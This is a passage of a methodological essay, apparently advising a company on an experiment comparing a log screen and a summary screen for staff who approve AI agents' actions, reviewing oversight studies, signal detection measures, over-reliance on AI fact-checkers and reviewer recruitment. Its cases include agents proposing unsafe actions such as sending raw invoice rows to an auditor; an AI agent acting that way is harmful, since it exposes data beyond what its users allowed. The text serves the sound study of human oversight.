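The printed statistics also have problems. Zhou and colleagues tested whether the four groups differed with the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the results and produces a number called H. The paper reports H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004 for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time, but three different outcomes would hardly ever give the same H to two decimal places. The value for time also fits badly with the rest of the data. The average times differ by less than 7 seconds and the standard deviations are 36 to 41 seconds, which would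 suggest an H of about 0.5, or about 5 if the test treated every answer as a separate observation. No two formats differed significantly in time when compared directly. Most likely, someone copied the accuracy result into the other two places.

The direct comparisons with plain text used a different test, so this mistake does not invalidate them. But one of them also has an impossible value, U = 300.8, since U can only be a whole number or end in .5. Re-running the analysis on the original data would be wise before relying on a borderline result such as the p-value of 0.047 for interactive text.

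Zhou and colleagues found no significant difference between formats for any single kind of error. They take the generally favourable pattern as a sign that the benefit is broad. However, each student saw only one example of each kind of error, so each comparison rests on about 31 answers per format and could easily miss a benefit confined to a few kinds.

### Same facts in a different order

Hossain and colleagues dealt with bundling more carefully. The first three of their four approval screens give progressively more information, and the fourth only reorganises it. On each screen, reviewers judged 120 unsafe and 120 legitimate requests in total.

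| What reviewers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 | 110 | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 52 | 108 | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| The same details, the user's instructions and a full log | 39 | 105 | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the action's effect | 29 | 103 | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

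Unsafe approvals fell by 37 between the first screen and the last. They fell by 27 when reviewers got more information and by another 10 when the same information was reorganised. Without the third screen, anyone comparing the new design with an ordinary prompt might have credited the layout with the whole improvement. The third screen adds both the user's instructions and the log, so their effects can't be separated.

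In the invoice case, the reorganised screen added a sentence stating that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor, and highlighted the two log entries that supported it. The designers chose not to label the action a violation because the log contained no such verdict.

The two screens arguably still don't provide the same information. The summary picks out two relevant events from a workflow of up to 12 steps, while reviewers who read the log have to find them on their own. The comparison is a fair test of organisation as long as the summary picks the right events, which it always did in the study. In a separate test, the software that would find these connections in practice detected 107 of 120 violations. Reviewers who had come to rely on the summary might miss some of the other 13, and Hossain and colleagues call for a study with deliberately wrong summaries.

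The results of the last step are also uncertain. After adjustment, comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the reorganised screen than with the log, with a 95% interval from 4.1 lower to 14.8 higher. Approval of legitimate requests was 1.7 points lower, with an interval from 10.9 lower to 7.5 higher. Reviewers were about 5.4 seconds faster, with an interval from 0.1 to 11.0 seconds faster, which just excludes zero.

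These intervals also assume comparable groups, but the paper states only that the 80 volunteers "were assigned" to their screens. If the groups were filled one after another as people signed up, most volunteers from one online community might have ended up with the same screen. The statistical adjustment would not have fixed this because, although it covers task type, workflow length and case order and allows for individual differences, it includes no measured characteristic of the reviewers, such as experience with agents. The paper is suitably cautious in describing the new screen as "associated with" fewer unsafe approvals. Until someone repeats the work with documented random assignment, this study is better evidence for how to design the conditions than for which screen to use.

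### When matching shrinks the pool

Reorganising a fixed record works only if the interfaces show the same underlying output. Lim and colleagues compared six ways for a model to reason, which produce different text. In one, GPT-5 simply gave an answer. In the others, it reasoned step by step, sampled several lines of reasoning and took a majority vote, made a plan and carried it out, split the problem into smaller ones, or adapted a template from earlier problems. Fifty people each saw all six formats for three problems, in random order.

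Lim and colleagues kept only problems that the model answered correctly in all six formats. Otherwise, a format that led the model to more wrong answers would have given its reviewers different cases. Of 140 candidate problems, 27 (19%) passed. Such filters quickly become stricter as formats are added. If the model solved 76% of problems in each format and its failures in different formats were unrelated, it would solve 58% of them in both of two formats, but only 19% in all six.

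The surviving problems are atypical because GPT-5 could solve them by any of the six methods, while people need to check an AI most carefully on problems that are hard for it. The filter also removed 113 problems on which GPT-5 had made its own error in at least one format, and the researchers then planted errors in some of the remaining correct solutions. The study therefore tests how well people find planted errors in reasoning about fairly easy problems. That is a legitimate question, but the answer might be different for the model's own errors on difficult problems.

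The formats still differed in other ways after filtering. Each used its own prompt, and Lim and colleagues acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail may partly reflect those prompts. For one of their three sets of problems, they could plant errors in only two of the six formats, so the overall scores are not all based on the same mix of cases.

Within those limits, participants most often preferred the plan-based format (26%, against 22% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning), but they located only 57.1% of planted errors in it, compared with 95.5% in the step-by-step format. The paper also stresses false alarms, which were lowest for step-by-step reasoning, at 7.7%, and highest for the format that split the problem up, at 20.8%. That difference is uncertain because each person judged each format for errors only once, and the percentages are consistent with 2 false alarms out of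 26 and 5 out of 24. All six versions of a problem also had the same correct answer, so anyone who had worked it out once could use it to check the other versions.

Zhou and colleagues asked how best to display a given piece of reasoning, while Lim and colleagues asked which kind of reasoning is easiest to check. The company is also asking about display, so it doesn't need to filter out the hard cases.

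### The objection that the task is artificial

All this control makes the task less like real work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, complain that experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. They interviewed 17 developers who use coding agents at work and found that checking finished work was only part of what they did. The developers also set limits before giving the agent a task, planned with it and watched it run. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was right. Twelve of the 17 worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, so habits elsewhere may differ. Still, an experiment that gives people 12 recorded actions to review leaves out most of what these developers did.

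The complaint applies to many studies. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) reviewed studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 of 22 used lay people or crowd workers. In 45% of the studies, the task was unrelated to the participants' expertise, and about a third simulated the AI instead of using a real one.

Measuring how many errors people catch requires knowing where the errors are. Interviews can show how developers say they check code, but not how many bugs they missed. The company needs to know which screen is better, not its staff's exact detection rate. The same screen may come out ahead even if busy employees catch half as many errors as attentive volunteers.

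This reply works only if the experiment keeps whatever makes the real task hard. Zhou and colleagues defend having undergraduates check school mathematics by arguing that checking a solution is a different skill from producing one, as reviewing code is from writing it. That is true, but an undergraduate can also solve such a problem from scratch and compare answers, which is seldom practical for someone approving a long workflow. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants could use a browser, and many did the agent's task themselves, which the researchers think may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Several participants said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

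There, the artificial setting probably hid a difference between the interfaces, but an artificial setting can also exaggerate one. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, so reviewers had good reason to keep reading. If only one request in a thousand were unsafe, people might soon stop reading either screen, and the better-organised one would lose its advantage.

Experimenters can plant errors without making everything else artificial. *Looks Fine to Me* planted silent defects in programming tasks and recorded what its 36 participants did and where they looked. Participants who missed the defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of it but misread it. A study that offered only "approve" and "reject" buttons would have recorded that participants missed the defects, but not why.

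The company should take its cases from real work, let reviewers open the files they could open on the job, and perhaps give them another task between requests. These changes make the results noisier, but a realistic test is more useful than a tidy comparison of a task that nobody does. The company should still use known errors and keep the cases equal across groups, because otherwise it could not interpret the results.

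### Confounds to check

Before recruiting anyone, the company can put its two screens side by side and look for the following differences.

- The amount of information. List every fact that each screen shows and how many clicks it takes to reach. If the summary displays the user's instructions and the log does not, add them to the log. A fact that is three clicks away on one screen is missing for anyone who doesn't click.
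- Text length. The summary might do better simply because it is shorter. A third group, with a log cut to the same number of words, would help to separate brevity from organisation.
- Loading speed. The time differences that Zhou and colleagues found were only 5 to 7 seconds per solution, so a delay of two seconds in drawing a diagram would distort them noticeably. Load all cases in advance and start the clock when the page is complete.
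- Novelty. People may pay more attention to a screen because it is unfamiliar. Avoid telling reviewers which version is new, and compare the earlier cases with the later ones. An advantage that shrinks during the session may be due to novelty, but one that lasts 20 minutes could still fade over months.
- Training time. Count the practice cases and the minutes of instruction, including any help that staff give during the session. Questions about the more complicated screen can easily turn into extra coaching.
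- Case difficulty. Check that both groups received the same number of faulty cases, the same kinds of error and workflows of similar length. Do this again after the study, because if long cases crash on one screen only, that group will have been left with the easier ones.

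## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors or only reject more

A screen can make reviewers more willing to reject actions without helping them see which ones are wrong. This raises their accuracy on faulty cases and lowers it on correct ones, so their overall accuracy score, the share of all cases they judge correctly, depends on how many of each the company included.

Suppose reviewers using interface A reject 80% of faulty cases and 40% of correct ones, while reviewers using interface B reject 70% and 10%.

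| Share of cases that are faulty | Accuracy with A | Accuracy with B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78% | 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 90 = 72% |
| 50% | 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 70% | 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 90 = 80% |
| 1% | 0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 60 = 60% | 0.01 × 70 + 0.99 × 90 = 90% |

The reviewers behave identically in every row, but A scores higher whenever more than 75% of the cases are faulty. It would therefore score higher with the mix that Zhou and colleagues used, where nine in ten solutions were wrong. When faults are rare, people can score well by accepting everything. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024) point out in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* that if 1% of people have a disease, a doctor can be right 99% of the time by declaring every patient healthy.

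The company therefore needs both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. Robson and colleagues asked 44 fingerprint experts and 44 untrained people whether pairs of prints came from the same finger. The experts recognised 77% of matching pairs and the novices 70%, but the experts wrongly declared a match for only 12% of non-matching pairs, compared with 52% for the novices. The false alarms in Lim and colleagues' study suggest that review interfaces can differ in this way too.

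### Sensitivity and readiness to reject

The two rates can favour different interfaces, as they do with A and B. Signal detection theory combines them in a way that doesn't depend on the mix of cases, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The theory assumes that every case arouses some degree of suspicion, and that the reviewer rejects any case that arouses more than a certain threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows two overlapping bell curves of the same width, one for correct cases and one for faulty ones, with a higher average for the faulty cases.

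Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. c is negative for people who reject readily and positive for people who want strong evidence before rejecting. In the formulas, z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

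```
d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)
c  = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A:  d′ = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095    c = −½ × (0.842 − 0.253) = −0.29
B:  d′ = 0.524 − (−1.282) = 1.806    c = −½ × (0.524 − 1.282) = +0.38
```

B's reviewers catch fewer faults than A's, but they are much better at telling faulty cases from correct ones (a d′ of about 1.81 against 1.10). The theory predicts that if B's reviewers shifted their threshold to reject 40% of correct cases, as A's do, they would catch 94% of the faulty ones. A's reviewers would catch only 43% if they shifted theirs to reject 10% of correct cases.

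In the company's experiment, the log group caught 65% of faulty actions and the summary group 75%. If both groups wrongly rejected 10% of correct actions, d′ would be 1.67 with the log and 1.96 with the summary. If the summary group's false alarm rate were 20% instead, its d′ would be only 1.52, and the summary would have made people reject more actions without making them better at telling faulty actions from correct ones. The two groups' d′ would be equal if the summary group's rate were about 16%, which, with 120 judgments of correct actions per group, is only seven or eight more false alarms than in the log group.

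Applying the same calculation to the pooled judgments for each of Hossain and colleagues' four approval screens gives d′ values of 1.26, 1.45, 1.60 and 1.77, from the short description to the reorganised screen. Between the first screen and the last, detection rose by 31 percentage points, but false alarms also rose, from 8% to 14%. At an 8% false alarm rate, reviewers using the last screen would have caught about 65% of unsafe requests instead of 76%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from better discrimination and the rest from a greater readiness to reject.

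Training can also leave it unclear whether people catch more errors or only reject more. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a session in which analysts saw 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones, which might have taught them to answer "AI" more often. Their d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36. Their criterion shifted slightly towards "AI", but the shift was not statistically significant, so most of the gain probably came from better discrimination.

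The criterion can also move while accuracy stays about the same. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) randomly assigned people to five versions of a word puzzle, and 290 participants remained after exclusions. They decided whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, either alone or with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between versions, but the three groups that received a recommendation had criteria 0.19 to 0.34 lower than the unaided group. A lower criterion here means accepting a theme on weaker evidence, because Benk and Miller count finding a real theme as a hit. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, a hit is rejecting an error, so a lower criterion means rejecting more readily. Comparing values of c across papers therefore requires checking how each one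 defines a hit.

### Perfect scores

A reviewer who rejects all six faulty cases has a detection rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Rates of exactly 0 or 1 are common when each person reviews so few cases. If every reviewer had B's true rates, 59% of them would have at least one such rate, compared with 30% if they had A's.

A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of rejections and 1 to the number of cases, separately for each kind of case. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it to score how well people recognise AI teammates. For a reviewer with a perfect record, six rejections out of six become 6.5 out of 7 (93%), none out of six becomes 0.5 out of 7 (7%), and d′ is 2.93. Another rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of cases of that kind. *A dual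 role of prestimulus spontaneous neural activity in visual object recognition* uses this rule, which would give the same reviewer a d′ of 2.77. The company should choose a rule before it sees the results.

Either correction makes d′ finite but distorts it. With six cases of each kind, the first rule would give an average d′ of about 1.02 for A and 1.59 for B, instead of 1.10 and 1.81. The gap shrinks by a fifth because B's reviewers have perfect scores more often. Giving each person more cases reduces the distortion. In *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, where listeners could score 24 out of 24, the same rule only lowers 100% to 98%. Calculating one d′ from a group's pooled judgments usually avoids the problem, but it hides differences between reviewers and tends to understate d′ when their thresholds vary.

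### How many cases should be faulty

Robson and colleagues recommend equal numbers of faulty and correct cases, which measures the detection rate and the false-rejection rate about equally well. If only 10% of the company's 12 cases were faulty, each reviewer would see about one, and the detection rate would be almost worthless. Keeping six faulty cases per reviewer would require 60 cases at a fault rate of 10% and 600 at 1%. At around 33 seconds per case, the median time for Hossain and colleagues' reorganised screen, each reviewer would need about half an hour for 60 cases and five and a half hours for 600.

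However, an even split is unrealistic, and people behave differently when errors are rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed experiments in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images, even though they knew the 10% figure in advance. As cancerous cells became more common, misses fell and false alarms rose.

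The mix of practice cases can also affect how many errors reviewers miss. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the real work and changed it only in the images that came with feedback. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when 20% did. The company should therefore report the mix of cases in both the practice and the main test.

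The company can use rates measured on an even split of faulty and correct actions to estimate what would happen at work. Suppose 1% of 10,000 actions are faulty. Reviewers using A would catch 80 of the 100 faulty actions and wrongly stop 3,960 correct ones. Those using B would catch 70 and wrongly stop 990. With A, reviewers would therefore raise 297 more false alarms for each additional fault they caught. Even a company willing to accept that many false alarms would do better to keep B and ask its staff to reject more readily.

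This estimate assumes that the rates stay the same when faults become rare, which the blood-cell results make doubtful. If rarity mainly changes people's threshold for rejecting a case, d′ should change less than either rate, though boredom could also lower d′. The best plan is probably to use equal numbers of faulty and correct cases for the main comparison, then run a longer session with one faulty case in ten for new reviewers on each screen.

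### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

If a language model writes the company's summaries, some will be wrong, so the company also needs to know how well reviewers do when the AI's help is right and when it is wrong. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) made this comparison at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Participants judged whether sentences written by the Gemini chatbot were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of valid runs that agreed as its confidence.

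They divided a pool of online workers into ten separate groups averaging 72 people each, though they don't describe the division as random. One group worked unaided, eight saw different parts of the fact-checker's output, and one saw two outputs supporting opposite verdicts. Each person rated about 36 sentences. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, since a company would most want a person to check these. The AI judged 60.5% of them correctly.

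| What participants saw | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is inferred from the group's overall score and the AI's accuracy. Overall, the group that saw the reasoning and verdicts did not differ significantly from the unaided group, but it gained about 15 points when the AI was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence score produced a similar pattern, with 84% correct when the AI was right and a significant loss when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this loss over-reliance and found no sign of it among people who saw only search results and quotations.

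The ranking again depends on how often the AI is right. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, the version with reasoning and verdicts would beat the quotations once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. That fits the researchers' observation that some fuller forms of assistance did better on sentences where the AI was more confident.

The evidence for over-reliance is strong (p < 0.001 for both versions with reasoning and verdicts), but the evidence that quotations improve overall accuracy is weaker (p = 0.023 in an analysis that compared nine kinds of assistance with none). In a later round, when the participants had more practice, quotations no longer helped significantly. Unaided people judged 74.1% of the difficult sentences correctly in that round, and the full output with confidence scores lowered accuracy to 70.0%.

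### What reviewers need to know

Calling something over-reliance implies that people relied on the AI more than they should have. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can say this only if participants had enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know their options, how researchers score each outcome, and enough about the probabilities to judge how likely each outcome is. Otherwise, they may score badly because they guessed differently about the task rather than because they reasoned poorly.

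In their imagined example, people decide whether to book flights using an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that each wrong decision costs them 50 cents. They don't know how often flights are delayed, and the AI's "confidence" doesn't give the probability that a given prediction is correct. Participants who also see an explanation follow wrong predictions more often, so the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. But even a perfectly rational participant could not have calculated the chance of a delay, so nobody can say how much reliance would have been right.

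Hullman and colleagues examined 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about flaws in people's choices. Only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition, and only 7 clearly used the same scoring rule to reward participants and to analyse their answers.

The argument limits what researchers can call a mistake, but it doesn't invalidate comparisons between interfaces. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomised experiment can show that one version led to more correct decisions. Jain and colleagues gave participants general warnings that the assistant could be wrong. Those who saw verdicts without confidence scores had little way of knowing that it was right on only about 60% of these sentences. The researchers had chosen the sentences because the assistant was unsure about them. Trusting it may have been reasonable given what participants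 knew, but the finding that verdicts and reasoning lowered accuracy when the assistant was wrong holds either way.

The scoring rule determines when a reviewer should reject a doubtful action on the company's behalf. If the rule penalizes missed faults and false alarms equally, a reviewer should reject any action that is more likely than not to be faulty. If it penalizes a missed fault ten times as heavily, a reviewer should reject any action with more than a 1 in 11 (9%) chance of being faulty. Reviewers who have to guess the penalties will choose different thresholds, which adds noise to both groups.

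The simplest solution is to tell all reviewers that half the actions are faulty and to pay the same bonus for every correct decision. Under signal detection theory, the best criterion is then zero. By that standard, A's reviewers reject too readily and B's not readily enough. The company can fairly judge them this way because they knew the fault rate and how they would be paid.

Real employees have goals and beliefs of their own, which participants don't automatically bring to an experiment. Hullman and colleagues give this reply to the objection that real employees never learn what share of actions is faulty. Knowing the share also matters less when the screen shows whether an action is faulty, as in the invoice case, where the log shows that the file contains raw rows. With only the bare prompt, a wrong approval is the interface's failure rather than the reviewer's.

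### Time, confidence and preference

The company should report reviewing time separately from accuracy. All the forms of assistance that Jain and colleagues tested made people slower, including the quotations that helped them. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, against 28.9 seconds for those who got a simple recommendation, with no significant difference in accuracy. Dividing correct answers by time would reward people who approve things without reading them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not.

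Reviewers should rate their confidence after every case so the company can check whether they know when they might be wrong. The ratings are useful only if they are lower on wrong decisions than on right ones. They were barely lower in *Looks Fine to Me*, where participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 tasks where they left a silent defect unresolved. In the first round, confidence averaged 4.12 when they left the defect unresolved and 4.30 when they fixed it. If the summary raised confidence equally on right and wrong decisions, it would make missed faults harder to notice later.

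Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing reviews by the same person. In *Looks Fine to Me*, when participants felt more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and run the code more often. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings overall did not check significantly more than others. A company that compares separate groups therefore can't conclude much if one group feels more thorough.

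Preference matters because staff may avoid or rush through a screen they dislike. With separate groups, the company can ask participants whether they would be willing to use the screen they tested every day, but their answers don't measure how well they check. Before the study, the company should decide how many extra false alarms and how much extra time it would accept for a given gain in detection.

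## Recruiting reviewers and screening for prior experience

The company wants to know which screen suits its staff, so before recruiting reviewers it should record whether those staff can program, how often they use AI agents, and how well they know the rules they enforce, such as which data an outside auditor may receive. People who have never supervised an agent may be reasonable stand-ins for new employees, but probably not for security specialists.

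### Where reviewers come from

Crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online, are the quickest to recruit. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, signed up 2,500 people in a single day on Prolific, a platform for research participants. The pay is modest. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, paid about $11 an hour to compare four interfaces for preparing a negotiation. Morris and Maes (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Source*, paid $16 for a programming tutorial of about an hour. At $15 an hour, 200 half-hour sessions would cost the company $1,500 plus the platform's fee. But crowdworkers vary widely in skill and work unsupervised.

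Students may take part for little money or for course credit, and researchers can supervise them, as Zhou and colleagues did by holding their study in a classroom. Supervision can reduce distraction. Xu and Malkin (2026) report in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that their online participants often browsed other websites during a survey, but the 88 students in their in-person pilot did not. Students also resemble one another in age and education, which reduces the variation in their scores but makes them a poor match for experienced staff.

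Freelancers can show samples of earlier work, so the company could hire people who have reviewed code or invoices. But it would have to negotiate with each one, and those who accept a one-off half-hour job may not be typical of their profession.

Domain experts are the hardest to find and the most expensive. At $100 an hour, 200 half-hour sessions would cost $10,000, if 200 suitable people agreed to take part. Researchers often rely on personal contacts. The legal study *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) recruited lay participants on Prolific but lawyers through school alumni. People recruited through contacts may share a school, an employer or a way of working, so they may be less varied than their profession as a whole.

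### Which experience to measure

At least five kinds of experience could affect how well someone catches an agent's errors. Knowledge of the task domain helps a reviewer see, for example, that raw invoice rows should not go to an auditor. Programming experience makes a log easier to read, and experience with AI tools teaches people what such tools tend to get wrong. Someone who has used a similar interface already knows where to look. People who have taken part in similar studies may expect planted errors.

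Crowdworkers are likely to have seen planted errors before. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 Prolific workers, who had made 712,930 submissions in a little over three years, or about 1,750 each. These workers used ChatGPT at least weekly and had agreed to share their data, so they may be more active than most. Still, a company that wants reviewers without this experience should ask about it.

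The simplest way to measure experience is to ask people to rate their own, but people use rating scales differently. For *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software*, Stadler, Katins and colleagues (2025) recruited 30 experts in user-experience design through Prolific, using the platform's filters for occupation and knowledge. These experts rated their competence in writing or interpreting user scenarios, the task of the study, at 4.13 out of 5 on average. The standard deviation was 1, so some of them must have chosen 3 or lower. The ratings don't show whether these people lacked expertise in the task or were being modest.

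Questions about specific behaviour, such as "How many times in the past month did you approve an action by an AI agent?", are better than "How experienced are you with agents?" because they leave less room for interpretation. In *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, an experiment on bidding against people and machines, Ferraz and Houf (2026) used a scale from never to daily to record how often people used AI.

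A short test measures skill more directly. The company could give everyone six practice cases on a plain screen that resembles neither the log nor the summary. With only six cases, luck still affects the score a lot. Someone who catches 65% of errors in the long run would typically score about 1.2 cases above or below their average of 3.9. This is precise enough to divide people roughly into stronger and weaker reviewers, but not to rank them. The test should use different kinds of error from the experiment, or people will learn what to look for.

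Researchers should take all these measurements before assigning participants to groups. Stadler and colleagues asked about competence after people had written their scenarios, some of them with help from an AI writing assistant. A good experience with the assistant could have raised someone's rating, so the rating can't be used as a measure of their competence before the study. In the company's case, people who had just struggled with the log might call themselves less experienced than equally experienced people who had used the summary.

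### Two-stage screening in a programming study

Morris and Maes screened Prolific workers with a separate survey about their programming experience, their interest in learning to make graphics with code, and their attitudes towards AI tools and human teaching assistants. They then invited those who wanted to learn, spoke fluent English, had a desktop or laptop computer and were not advanced programmers. The main study followed one or two days later.

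The study recruited 150 people and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Everyone worked through the same tutorial and got feedback from the same AI model. One group received it after 5 seconds, labelled as AI feedback. Another received it after 60 seconds with the same label. The third also waited 60 seconds but was told, falsely, that a human teaching assistant had written it. Two people submitted no code and were excluded, leaving 148 in groups of 49, 49 and 50. Of the 148, 78 had never programmed and 70 had some introductory experience.

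Recording experience beforehand was useful because people with more experience wrote more complex programs. Morris and Maes therefore adjusted the complexity scores for experience before comparing the groups. After this adjustment, people who waited 60 seconds for AI feedback still wrote more complex programs than those who got it immediately (d = 0.55, p = 0.008).

Of the 50 people told that their assistant was human, 23 did not believe it. Morris and Maes suspect that two screening questions about AI had made participants think of AI as a possible source. The company faces a similar risk if it asks, "How often do you check where an agent's files come from?" Both groups would then start with the idea that the summary is supposed to give them. A neutral question about how often participants use agents would be safer.

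Screening in two stages also makes cheating harder. People who want to qualify for paid studies may say yes to everything, so the first survey should not reveal which answers lead to an invitation. The company could list ten software tools, including one that does not exist, and exclude anyone who claims to use the fake one. A five-minute survey of 400 people, paid at $15 an hour, would add $500 to the cost.

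### One level of experience or several

Admitting only novices, or only experienced people, makes reviewers more alike and the result more precise, but the gain can be smaller than expected. Suppose half the available reviewers have used agents before and catch 80% of faulty actions on average, while the other half catch 60%.

```
Variance among all reviewers:                25² = 625
Part due to the gap between the two levels:  (20/2)² = 100
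Variance within one level:                   625 − 100 = 525
Standard deviation within one level:         √525 = 22.9 points
Reduction in the number of people needed:    100/625 = 16%
```

The company can get most of this gain without turning anyone away by admitting both levels, assigning people at random within each, and accounting for level in the analysis.

Recruiting reviewers with only one level of experience also narrows the conclusion, because a study of newcomers alone would not show whether the summary helps experienced staff. Morris and Maes reasonably excluded advanced programmers, who would have learned little from a beginners' tutorial, but their results do not apply to that group.

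Restricting the study to one experience level makes sense when all the eventual users are at that level, or when few people from the other level are available. With only five experts among 40 reviewers, for example, the company would learn almost nothing about experts.

### When expertise comes with other differences

A comparison between experts and novices can't be a true experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign experience. Experts also differ from novices in other ways, as a study of tutors shows.

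In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 Prolific workers to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively, for instance by mentioning the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". After a short training module, everyone judged 20 responses with each of five interfaces. One interface offered no help. The others showed an AI's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted passages, or with both. The AI was right on 16 of every 20 responses.

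| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 22.3 | 39.2 |
| Women | 30 of 47 | 20 of 48 |
| Correct without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Correct across all five interfaces | 71.2% | 74.7% |
| Wrong when the AI's verdict, shown alone, was wrong | 66.0% | 75.5% |

The crowdworkers did slightly but significantly better overall, by 3.5 points (p = 0.024). Chen, Li and colleagues conclude that experienced tutors often override correct advice, while novices gain from following it. That may be true, but any of several other differences between the groups could also explain the gap. The tutors were 17 years younger on average, more often women, and recruited differently. Prolific workers may also be more used to following a study's instructions, or more worried that a researcher will reject their work.

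The task was also a poor test of expertise. In each set of 20 responses, 13 were effective, so someone who approved everything would have scored 65%. Without AI, neither group did much better than that. By contrast, Robson and colleagues found that fingerprint experts made far fewer false matches than novices. Those experts compare fingerprints for a living, whereas tutors give praise but seldom grade it. The company should therefore ask people about their experience of checking as well as their experience of the subject.

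None of this undermines the study's interface comparisons, because every participant used all five interfaces. Comparisons between separate groups would also hold up if each group had a similar share of tutors, but the result would be impossible to interpret if tutors used one interface and crowdworkers the other.

Stadler and colleagues avoided some of these problems by recruiting both experts and laypeople through Prolific. The two groups had almost the same average age (33.7 and 33.8) and nearly the same number of women (9 and 10 out of 30). But this weakened their definition of expertise, which relied on what people had told the platform about themselves. The filters they list for laypeople concern jobs and computer use, and none excludes people with design experience.

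### Representative samples and comparable groups

A sample is representative if it resembles the population that the researchers want to draw conclusions about, and groups are comparable if they resemble each other. A study can have either without the other. If the company randomly assigned 200 computer science students to its two screens, the groups would probably be comparable, but they would not represent its staff. If it recruited people who matched its staff in age and experience and then gave the log to everyone over 40, the sample would be representative, but the company could not separate the effect of the log from the effect of age.

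Quotas help make the sample representative. If 60% of the company's approvers have used agents before, the company can stop admitting experienced people once it has 120 of them and fill the other 80 places with novices. The quotas should match the eventual users. A test of an approval screen for office staff doesn't need a sample that mirrors the whole adult population, although one is useful for an opinion survey.

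Quotas work only for the characteristics they cover. Sehgal and colleagues used no quotas in their survey and compared their sample with all active Prolific workers in the same countries. Most demographic differences were modest, but people with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented. A company could recruit reviewers who match its staff on age and gender and still get people who are unusually practised at taking part in research.

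The company can check more directly whether the crowdworkers match its own staff by giving the six-case skill test to a few dozen staff members. If the two groups' scores are similar, the crowdworkers are more plausible stand-ins. If most of the staff get all six cases right, the company should look for more skilled reviewers.

Published studies often omit the participant details readers need to judge any of this. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, reviewed 121 user studies of systems that explain their output. Only 60 of the studies reported participants' ages, 56 their gender, 57 their knowledge of the subject and 34 their knowledge of AI. The searches ended in January 2024, so reporting may have improved since.

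Failing to report participants' ages does not invalidate a randomised comparison. But 81 of the 121 studies had fewer than 100 participants, so the groups in some of them may well have differed in age by chance. Without the ages, readers can't tell whether this happened or what sort of people the results apply to.

### Careless and repeat participants

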